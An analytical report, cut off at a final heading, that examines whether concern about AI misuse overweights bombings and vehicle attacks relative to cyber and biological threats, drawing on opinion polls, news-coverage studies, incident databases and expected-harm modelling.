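# Attention and Expected Harm in AI Misuse: Explosives and Vehicle Attacks Compared with Cyber and Biological Threats

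## What is being claimed, and what would make it true?

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write software and explain scientific work to almost anyone who asks, including some people who want to hurt others. Using an AI system to hurt others is usually called misuse, as distinct from harm caused by the system's own errors. Governments, AI companies and researchers try to prevent misuse, but their staff and money are limited, so they have to decide which kinds to worry about most.

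One view holds that people worry about the wrong kinds of AI misuse. On this view, they think first of bombs and of trucks ramming crowds because such attacks are dramatic, and they neglect cyberattacks and biological weapons, two less dramatic dangers that AI makes much worse. The view has no canonical author or text, and its short form combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

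### The three threats

A conventional attack is violence with explosives, vehicles, firearms, blades or drones, without chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) material. The clearest example is the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. Ryan Brobst, a defense analyst, writes in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the 16-year-old behind a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 used generative AI to prepare the attack and draft a manifesto. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) opens with the arrest of a Montreal teenager in August 2026. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the possible planning of a school attack.

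Cyber misuse is the use of AI to break into or damage computer systems, or to extort people through them. For example, a gang might have an AI model write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from low-skilled individuals with better phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) to states developing advanced malware. Some totals for "cybercrime" also include online fraud that involves no break-in, a related problem that should be labeled separately in any figure that includes it.

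Biological misuse is the use of AI to help obtain, make or release a harmful biological agent. The standard worry is that a person with some scientific training will use a chatbot as a laboratory tutor. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Research that might contribute to a weapon is still a long way from an attack.

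"Vehicles" can refer to at least four kinds of attack. An attacker may drive into a crowd, as one did in New Orleans on January 1, 2025. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, report that he scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and rammed the crowd with an electric truck. A vehicle may instead carry a bomb, or it may be a drone or a remote-controlled car. Brobst reports in Breaking Defense that Islamic State operatives have consulted AI about designing remote-controlled vehicles to deliver homemade bombs. Someone might also take over a driverless car. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, in CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), list autonomous vehicles among the delivery methods terrorists could in theory innovate with.

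AI could help much more with some of these variants than with others. Ramming a crowd takes hardly any skill beyond driving, so a chatbot has little to teach. Hijacking a driverless car takes hacking, so the same event is both a cyber intrusion and a vehicle attack. An estimate that includes it in both categories counts the victims twice.

"Quiet" is a poor fit for biological weapons. An engineered epidemic that killed large numbers of people would attract enormous attention, even if the pathogen spread unnoticed at first. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which ranks bioweapons as its top concern among new weapons, notes that pathogens often spread undetected. The subject is also not obviously short of attention. Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies fixate on CBRN weapons and overlook conventional attacks, and an opinion piece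 in TIME likewise faults the field for dwelling on a lone terrorist with a virus.

### Four claims, and whose concern they are about

Spelled out, the view comes to this:

1. Concern about AI misuse centers on conventional attacks.
2. Cyber misuse and biological misuse receive less concern.
3. Cyber misuse and biological misuse carry more added harm, that is, harm that would not occur without AI.
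4. Attention should therefore move from conventional attacks to the other two.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. If people worry most about deepfakes or lost jobs, then concern does not center on conventional attacks, even if people worry still less about hacking and pathogens. Biology might draw more concern than bombs while hacking draws less, in which case "the other two" would have to be discussed separately. The claims about concern could also all be right and the comparison of harms wrong, in which case people would be worrying about roughly the right thing.

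The statements about concern also don't specify who is concerned. The public, the news media and institutions each have their own pattern of attention, and each pattern has to be measured differently. Surveys measure what the public worries about, and story counts measure news coverage. The priorities of institutions, meaning AI companies, governments and expert bodies, show in whom they hire, which rules they write and which dangers they test for. A claim that is true of the public may be the reverse of the truth for institutions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, is one institutional example that points that way. Its account of malicious use has one section on cyberattacks and another on biological and chemical risks, but none on conventional attacks.

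Existing measurements do not always separate the three threats. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a single category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which covers malware, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. T-Mobile's warning to investors about hackers with AI tools falls into the same category as a warning about bombs would. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Its category of dangerous capabilities combines AI-enabled cyberweapons with chemical and biological threats, and includes mass harm from malfunctioning or misaligned AI as well as from malicious people. A high score in either category indicates concern about large-scale harm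 but doesn't identify which threat is causing it, so the categories are too coarse for this dispute.

The word "concern" is also ambiguous. 80,000 Hours quotes a caveat from a large survey of AI researchers that respondents might call a scenario concerning because they think it especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and the answers cannot show which. Someone who rates an engineered virus as more concerning than a truck bomb may believe that the truck bomb is far more probable, so either threat could have the higher expected harm in their view.

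### How to count the harm that AI adds

Whether cyber and biological misuse "carry more added harm" depends on how a world with AI compares to one without it. The first part of that comparison is uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what other available tools already give. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift by dividing how well people do a task with AI by how well they do it with only search engines, documents and other ordinary resources. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has turned someone incapable of harm into a viable threat.

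The answer can depend entirely on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the increase a model brings beyond the risk from existing models or other technologies, so existing chatbots count as part of the baseline. This definition suits a company deciding whether one more release matters, but it can hide a trend. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that constant comparison with existing models could let the total risk grow exponentially. If ten successive models each raise a risk by 10 percent over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Measuring how much risk AI as a whole adds requires comparison with a world without AI.

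High uplift does not have to mean much harm. If AI doubles the toll of a kind of attack that kills one person a year, it adds one death. If it raises by a tenth the toll of something that kills 10,000, it adds 1,000. So the comparison needs two more quantities. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. Added harm is expected harm with AI available minus expected harm without it. For a single type of attack, the calculation reduces to a product:

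*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success*

*added harm per year = that product with AI − that product without AI*

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their method on the same three terms. They first estimate each term for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how the terms change as AI improves. Their cyber models split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year, which gives four factors. Murray and colleagues find that AI can increase any of them. Because the factors multiply, expected harm would rise about fivefold if AI raised each by half, although no single change would look dramatic. A test of what a model knows is therefore not enough to estimate expected harm, because it bears mainly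 on the chance of success and does not measure how many people want to carry out the attack.

An invented example shows what the product captures and what it leaves out.

| Invented threat, without AI | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | 200 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| Rare and vast | 0.01 (one per century) | 10% | 100,000 | 100 |

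The two threats have the same expected harm, at 100 deaths a year each. If AI raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent for the frequent threat and from 10 to 20 percent for the rare one, expected deaths rise to 120 and 200. AI therefore adds 20 deaths a year from the frequent threat and 100 from the rare one. Someone who holds the original view would say that this example is a simplified version of the real situation.

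But AI's effect would be easier to observe for the frequent threat, which kills about 1,000 people in a decade without AI and about 1,200 with it. A careful statistician might notice that difference. The rare threat most likely kills nobody in either case. Even after AI has doubled the risk, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 98 percent. All of the rare threat's expected harm is tail risk, the part that comes from rare, very large events, so a decade without attacks is almost no evidence about whether AI has made it worse. Estimates of such harm can't rely on death counts and have to come mostly from expert judgment about each step of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes this approach for a lone attacker who starts an epidemic, and estimates about 12,000 added expected deaths a year if future AI passes certain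 tests of laboratory and planning help.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, objected to the idea that equal expected harm means equal risk. Multiplying probability by consequence, they wrote, equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, which is "clearly not the same thing at all." They proposed keeping the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and plotting the chance that harm exceeds any given size. In the invented example, the frequent threat can never kill more than 200 people in a year, while the rare one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000. A government that fears collapse more than steady losses could reasonably put the rare threat first, even before accounting for AI. Expected harm remains the most useful single number for comparing threats, but anyone who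 reports it should also report the probability of extreme harm.

The comparison also needs a common unit, because the SaferAI cyber models measure harm in dollars and Righetti measures it in deaths. Righetti equates the 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a life. A different value per life would change how biological harm compares with cyber harm, even if the facts stayed the same. The comparison needs a date as well, since a ranking that was wrong for the AI of 2024 could be right for the AI of 2027.

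### What would justify moving attention

Even if the view is right about both expected harm and the current pattern of concern, the advice to move attention needs a further premise, that an additional hour or dollar prevents more harm when spent on cyber or biological misuse than on bombs and vehicles. A dollar may prevent more harm when spent on a smaller danger with a cheap remedy than on a large one with no available remedy. The advice also depends on whose attention would move. If AI companies already put biology first while the public thinks about truck bombs, telling the companies to care more about biology would address a problem they do not have.

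The CTC Sentinel article comes closest to this view among published work, but it supports only part of it. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that attention is among the scarcest resources in national security, so every hour spent on AI-enabled terrorism is lost to something else. They think cyberattacks by hostile states and organized criminals could be far more likely and far more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism, though they grant that AI has not yet changed cybercrime much. But they treat terrorist bioweapons as a leading example of the hypothetical catastrophes that draw resources away, because making and using such weapons still takes a great deal of skill, and actual terrorists have been using knives and vehicles. Their argument would shift attention toward cyber misuse and away from terrorist bioweapons.

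## Which AI threats does the public worry about most?

When pollsters give people a list of AI risks, the top answers are usually job loss, misinformation, fraud and loss of privacy. Among kinds of misuse, people rank terrorism below more everyday ones. Public concern about AI therefore does not seem to center on conventional attacks. It is harder to say whether people worry more about bombs than about hacking and pathogens, because no pollster appears to have published a survey asking the same people separately about the use of AI in bombings or vehicle attacks, in cyberattacks and in biological weapons.

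Overall concern is high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 56 percent were more concerned about AI's risks and 18 percent were more excited about its growth. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

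Terrorism still worries slightly more voters in the United States than AI does. In a Fox News poll of March 2026, 73 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists and 70 percent about attacks by other terrorists, compared with 66 percent about AI. These figures don't show whether voters connect the two threats.

### What people pick from a list

In the largest recent poll, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. By that generous measure, 64 percent worried about job loss, 56 percent about cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) and 52 percent about misinformation.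 Each of the other 17 harms worried fewer than half of respondents.

Somewhere between 27 and 50 percent of respondents cited terrorism. That is more than cited AI "going rogue," which came last at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Anthropic names criminal use and surveillance among the most common fears, but not terrorism. The term "terrorism" also doesn't specify a weapon, so one person who selects it may picture a truck bomb and another an engineered virus.

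AI-powered fraud was the most common concern in a JL Partners poll of more than 3,000 people, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Thirty-seven percent put it among their top three concerns, according to *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026). Inaccurate information from chatbots followed at 32 percent and surveillance at 28 percent, while 18 percent chose political bias. The article's examples of fraud are cloned voices, fake celebrity endorsements and bogus investment clubs. These are all online fraud, so the 37 percent figure is weak evidence of how many people fear cyberattacks.

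A smaller study found a similar pattern. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and job loss came fourth. "Slaughterbots," weapons that pick and kill targets without human oversight, came sixth. That item covers drones, but its description is mostly about war, with Ukraine as the example. The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain, since only the top three concerns rated clearly higher than the bottom twelve.

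Campaigners have also found that people respond more to harms that affect their daily lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to learn how to mobilize the public. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. Messages about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, did worst in every demographic group.

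### How the question changes the answer

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) ranks AI issues in nearly the reverse of Anthropic's order, and job loss does not come first. The nonprofit, which lobbies on AI policy, had the pollster Morning Consult ask voters in February 2025 which AI issues they wanted the Trump administration to address.

| | Anthropic | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
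|---|---|---|
| Date | November–December 2025 | February 2025 |
| Sample | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | 2,076 registered voters |
| Task | Flag harms of personal concern, then rate worry | Select all issues the administration should address |
| Job loss | 64% | 46% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 57% |
| Closest item to an attack | Terrorism, between 27% and 50% | National security, 63% |

Job loss leads misinformation by 12 points in one poll and trails it by 11 in the other. This is probably partly because the two tasks measure different things. A bookkeeper may worry about losing her job to AI and still doubt that the president can do anything about it, whereas national security is clearly the government's responsibility. The order of the questions may also have mattered. In the published results, seven questions about China, foreign adversaries and American competitiveness come before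 this one, so respondents were already thinking about security when they reached it. But the samples differ and the polls are nine months apart, so the whole reversal can't be attributed to wording.

"National security" is also a broad label. In MacKenzie's *Poll*, the group's announcement of the results, a senior vice president calls for protection against "bio, chemical, and other AI national security risks." The poll's questions mentioned cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, espionage and surveillance, but not biological or chemical weapons. Seventy-six percent of voters thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States.

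Two surveys that asked the same people both questions found more concern about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 49 percent chose one of the two highest risk ratings for AI's effect on society, but only 24 percent did so for its effect on themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55 percent expressed high concern for society and 35 percent for their own lives. Most people have a job or know someone who does, but hardly anyone expects to be the victim of a bombing. A question about personal concern, like Anthropic's, therefore probably favors job loss over terrorism, and a question about dangers to the country might narrow the gap.

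Poll results also depend heavily on how many answers people may give. More than three in four Americans are concerned about AI making phishing scams more convincing, according to YouGov's *As AI tech advances, how concerned are Americans about financial phishing scams?*, from 2025. Yet only 37 percent put AI fraud in their top three in the JL Partners poll. These results are compatible because someone who worries about ten things can name only three of them. If bioweapons were everyone's fourth-greatest fear, they would score zero in a "top three" poll and 100 percent in a poll that asked about them alone. "Top three" questions are better for finding what people worry about most, and "how concerned" questions are better for finding whether they worry about a threat at all.

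When people rate threats one at a time, they also tend to express high concern about almost all of them, which makes it hard to tell which threats worry them most. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77 percent of Americans worried that AI could sow political chaos and 71 percent that it could permanently eliminate too many jobs (*US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, The Daily Star). A different issue ranks first when the question is whether AI "helps" or "hurts". *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026, Fox News) reports that 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 56 percent that it hurts job creation.

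Another weakness of lists is that they remind people of dangers they would not have thought of. An open question avoids this by letting people answer in their own words. The polling firm Civiqs used one to ask why AI is unsafe, in a survey of over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. *Public Perceptions of AI* (Civiqs, 2025) lists the main reasons as inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. So some people do think of misuse without prompting. But someone has to sort thousands of free answers into categories, and "malicious use by bad actors" could cover romance scams, ransomware or bombings.

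Prompted questions often use similarly broad categories, such as "misuse by bad actors," which was among the most common concerns in the Public First survey. If 30 percent of people feared AI fraud, a different 30 percent feared hacking and another 30 percent feared terrorist attacks, then 90 percent would fear "misuse by bad actors," although no single kind of misuse would worry more than 30 percent. In May 2026, 83 percent of 750 Republican voters were at least somewhat concerned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit AI to cause serious harm, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether they were worried about hacking, espionage or bombings.

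### Bombs, hacking and pathogens

Several polls mention cyberattacks and biological weapons together, so their results don't show which threat worries people more. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 59 percent supported government testing of AI models for national security risks, with cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks given as examples. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's Republican sample, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay an AI system that posed "a serious cybersecurity or biological threat." The question writers chose these threats as examples and did not mention bombs or vehicle attacks.

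At least one poll question covers only AI-enabled cyberattacks. In a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025, 85 percent were concerned about such attacks, according to Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*; 58 percent were very or extremely concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned. The public therefore doesn't seem to be neglecting this threat. But the result can't show whether people worry more about cyberattacks than about AI-aided bombings, because a matching question about bombings might have produced a figure as high or higher.

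Biology is a better candidate for a threat the public overlooks. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, with about 2,000 respondents in each country, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. The foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, reports that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. Biosecurity and pandemic prevention was an exception. People expected AI to do more good there over the next five years than in any other area in the survey. They also rated it as one of the least serious problems today.

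The survey suggests that when most people were asked about "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", they didn't think first of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't show that they are unaware of this risk, because the category combines stopping weapons with coping with the next COVID-19. A respondent who expects AI to speed up vaccines may also fear that it will help terrorists. The result gives some support to the view that biological misuse gets too little public concern, but it doesn't show that bombs get more.

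Polls that ask about these dangers without mentioning AI are only a rough guide to which AI threats people worry about. The Daily Signal's article on bioterrorism preparedness, *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, reports that 37 percent of respondents were concerned about terrorism and 34 percent about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while 29 percent were "extremely" concerned about a biological attack. This order fits the original view. But the gap between terrorism and cyberattacks is only three points, and "terrorism" can include biological and cyber attacks. People also may not carry these fears over to AI in the same proportions.

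### The 2019 survey

An older survey of 2,000 Americans found a different order. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization then based at Oxford, published it in 2019. Respondents each considered five global risks drawn at random from a list of 15, and estimated both how likely each risk was to happen within ten years and how bad its effects would be. The shares below add up the relevant answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

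| Global risk | Gave it at least a 60% chance | Expected severe or catastrophic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | 62% | 61% |
| Large-scale terrorist attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 35% | 52% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 69% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 35% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 26% | 37% |

Americans thought large cyberattacks were both more likely and more damaging than large terrorist attacks, so the survey showed no sign that the public fears bombs and overlooks hackers. But respondents rated these dangers in general, not attacks aided by AI. The survey also defined a global risk as one that would harm at least a tenth of the world's population, far more people than a vehicle attack could.

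The results for biology depend heavily on the label. Synthetic biology ranked last on likelihood, and 16 percent of those asked about it had no opinion about how bad its effects would be. Weapons of mass destruction, which the survey defined to include biological weapons, had the highest share of respondents expecting severe or catastrophic effects. The survey asked about likelihood separately, and fewer people expected weapons of mass destruction than terrorist attacks.

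Respondents answered before the COVID-19 pandemic, when only about a third thought a rapid, massive spread of infectious disease was likely. They also answered before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when few people had used a general-purpose chatbot and AI was an abstract danger. By March 2026, two-thirds of voters in the Fox News poll were extremely or very concerned about AI. The 2019 list also treated AI, cyberattacks and synthetic biology as separate risks, which makes less sense now that people can use AI to write malware or ask it about pathogens.

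That survey's design would still suit the present dispute. A pollster could describe an AI-aided bombing, a vehicle attack, a computer break-in and a biological attack in equally plain words, show them in random order, and ask how likely and how harmful each would be. The pollster would need to word the questions carefully, because "terrorism" makes people think of deaths, while "cybersecurity" mostly makes them think of passwords. Even a good poll could not show whether fear of one threat reduces fear of another, which would require an experiment.

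## Which AI threats does the news cover most?

Most news about the harms of AI concerns jobs, politics, deception, privacy and bias, and very little concerns bombings or vehicle attacks. Hacking gets equally little coverage in the only sample that researchers sorted by hand in enough detail to tell. In the news generally, terrorism gets thousands of times more coverage than its share of deaths would suggest. News in general therefore favors dramatic violence much more than news about AI does.

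Coverage of AI's dangers has grown fast. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the Wall Street Journal for articles that contained both an AI term, such as "chatbot," and a risk term, such as "threat" or "fear." These articles rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. The filter is loose, since an article can mention AI in one paragraph and fear of a recession in another. Shen used a statistical model to find 18 recurring topics in these articles, then read a sample from each and dropped four topics that had little to do with AI harm. The remaining topics included cybersecurity, employment and geopolitical conflict. This method will miss a threat that appears in only a handful of articles, so it can't measure coverage of bombings or pathogens.

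### What articles about AI harms discuss

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 40 terms related to AI, kept only established news outlets, and downloaded the 31,252 articles they could reach. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarized each negative effect in a sentence. It also assigned each negative effect to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. It found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles. On 300 effects that the researchers had labeled themselves, the model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy on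 which 1 is perfect.

Two categories received the most coverage in every country except Israel, where discrimination and toxic content narrowly came second. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each one.

| Country | Malicious actors and misuse | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 38% | 37% |
| India | 35% | 29% |
| Australia | 39% | 35% |
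| Israel | 35% | 25% |
| South Africa | 33% | 45% |

Across the whole sample, about 36 percent of articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm and 33 percent mentioned misuse. Discrimination and toxic content came next at 20 percent, followed by system failures and misinformation at 19 percent each. An article could count in more than one category. American outlets published nearly two-thirds of the articles, so the overall figures mostly describe American news.

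The misuse category accounts for a third of articles, but it covers much more than attacks. One subcategory covers disinformation, propaganda and surveillance, and another covers fraud, scams, plagiarism and humiliating fake images. The remaining subcategory combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, as the study of large companies' responses to AI risks did. The published shares aren't broken down by subcategory.

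Some of the articles counted as covering misuse were ordinary political argument. Right-leaning American outlets had the highest share of misuse articles, at 43 percent. According to Allaham and colleagues, these included complaints that the government would misuse AI to push a "leftist agenda." Left-leaning outlets, at 36 percent, worried about AI spreading far-right content, and very few of their articles discussed AI advising terrorist groups on biological weapons.

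*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a larger study by the same three researchers, uses a different set of categories and so groups the threats differently. It covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, again from GDELT and from the same period.

| Category | Share of articles | Misuse it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Fraud, along with other deception |
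| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Hacking and other online crime |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | None of the three threats |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Violence, extremism and weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | None specifically |
| Environmental | 1.9% | None |

These shares can't be used to rank the threats either. Hacking belongs to a category that consists mostly of privacy and discrimination stories, so the 32.9 percent is almost useless for measuring coverage of hacking. Content safety combines weapons with hate speech, child abuse material and sexual deepfakes. One of its examples is Sarai, the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill Queen Elizabeth II. GPT-4o also did worse with this scheme, with an average F1 score of only 0.60, and the researchers reported results only for the six of the twelve categories that it detected best.

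The study's hand-sorted sample is more useful. Two of the researchers labeled 1,060 negative effects using finer categories, and they agreed almost completely. They put 140 effects under economic harm and 100 under deception and manipulation, which includes fraud. Only 12 were labeled violence and extremism, and 11 were labeled online crime, such as cyberattacks. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of violence and hacking in AI news, and each accounts for about 1 percent of the effects. Two more articles about hackers could have reversed their order. The violence category also includes warfare and all weapon development, so bombings and vehicle attacks alone account for at most about 1 percent.

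The two studies share authors, a database and dates, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both samples end before the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 and the Pirkkala stabbing that May, two of the best-known cases of AI use in a conventional attack. Coverage of such attacks has probably grown since. Both studies include only articles that mention AI, which is the right choice for measuring concern about AI misuse but leaves out nearly all reporting on terrorism.

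### Counting incidents

Another approach is to count reported events. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor uses the groups that involve AI, and by late November 2026 it listed about 19,349 incidents and hazards.

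The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (deepfakes and other AI-made content), child safety, privacy, health and cyberattacks. Over time, some themes took a growing share of coverage, some surged intermittently and some shrank. This scheme suits this question better than the MIT categories because it gives cyberattacks their own theme, while the MIT categories combine them with weapons.

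However, a threat's share of coverage can fall even as the number of reports about it rises. If reports of cyberattacks went from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 200, their share would fall from 20 to 15 percent. AI incidents as a whole have followed a similar pattern. In a conference talk in January, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in the news was rising but that their rate, relative to all AI events, was stable. According to the monitor's website, incidents are a falling share of AI news. Much of the growth in stories about AI harm therefore reflects growth in AI coverage overall.

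In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of incidents. They used language models to search hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news records for reports of specific AI incidents, and to group reports of the same incident. They found 54,386 incidents in about 265,000 reports, up to the end of 2025. The most common type was an AI system that worked badly, at 19.8 percent. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came next at 18.2 percent, ahead of fraud and targeted manipulation at 11.8 percent.

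Attacks are much more prominent here than in the 27-country sample, partly because Zhang and colleagues count events and leave out general discussion of jobs or inequality. But they also use the MIT subcategories, which give a ransomware attack and a bombing the same label. The model that assigned the labels made many mistakes (its F1 score averaged only 0.37 across subcategories), so the true order of the leading types could easily be different.

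Incident counts also don't measure attention, because some incidents get far more coverage than others. About 30 percent of the incidents in *RiskNet* appeared in only one report each, while the most heavily covered incident appeared in 151. A type of attack could make up 1 percent of incidents but 10 percent of coverage if a few cases were widely reported.

Fraud and disinformation seem to account for most of the recent growth in reported misuse. TIME reported that incidents involving malicious actors, mainly scams and disinformation, had increased eightfold since 2022. That fits the polls in which Americans named AI fraud as a top concern.

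### Terrorism in ordinary news

Outside AI coverage, strong evidence shows that violence gets outsized attention in the news. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), by Hannah Ritchie of the research publication Our World in Data, compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian. Students at the University of California, San Diego had collected the data. Heart disease caused about 30 percent of the deaths in the comparison and received 2 to 3 percent of the coverage. Terrorism caused less than 0.01 percent of the deaths and received about a third of the coverage. Terrorism's share of coverage was almost 4,000 times its share of deaths. For homicide, it was 31 times.

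Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu updated the comparison in October 2025, using American deaths in 2023 and coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of the deaths and 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. The ratio of coverage share to death share was 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism.

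So few Americans die in terrorist attacks in most years that the ratio depends heavily on the exact number of deaths, so its increase from 4,000 to 18,000 doesn't mean that newspapers' emphasis on terrorism quadrupled. If deaths rose tenfold and coverage tripled, the ratio would fall by 70 percent. The two versions also use different outlets. Both support the broad finding that terrorism receives far more coverage than its death toll alone would justify.

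This is good evidence for part of the original view, since most terrorism is conventional violence. But the comparison can't show that cyber or biological misuse is neglected. Ransomware and fraud mostly cause financial losses, so a ratio based on deaths hardly applies to them. The ratio doesn't work for biological weapons either, because in a year when nobody dies in a biological attack, a single article would count as infinitely too much coverage, even if the expected harm were enormous.

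### Why a bombing makes the news

A bombing gives reporters a time, a place, witnesses and pictures. More stories follow as the police name a suspect, the families speak and a trial begins. Fraud rarely gives reporters any of this material. If callers with cloned voices took $500 each from 10,000 people over a year, the losses would total $5 million, but an editor would have no particular day to put them on the front page. Many victims never tell anyone, and those who do may not know the voice was artificial.

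Databases built from news reports have the same bias. *RiskNet* counted a report as an event only if it identified an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. A report of a car bombing by someone who used ChatGPT easily meets this standard, but Zhang and colleagues would have classed a statistic about rising phishing losses as general discussion and excluded it.

Fraud does get into the news when the case is unusual or the victim is well known. One of the monitor's entries for late November 2026 is an attempt to defraud the city government of Naples with an AI-generated bank transfer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, cites criminals who imitate the voices of senior American officials, a practice the FBI has recorded since April 2025. But the number of stories is a poor guide to the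 amount of money lost.

Coverage can also jump when the danger has not changed, because reporters look for similar cases after a famous one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using methods from disease surveillance to separate real changes in danger from changes in attention. The model combines incident reports with a measure of exposure, such as the miles autonomous cars drive in California. It corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search data to estimate public attention. Exposure would be hard to measure for the threats discussed here, since there is no public count of how many would-be bombers or hackers ask an AI system for help.

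### Hacking and biological weapons in 2026

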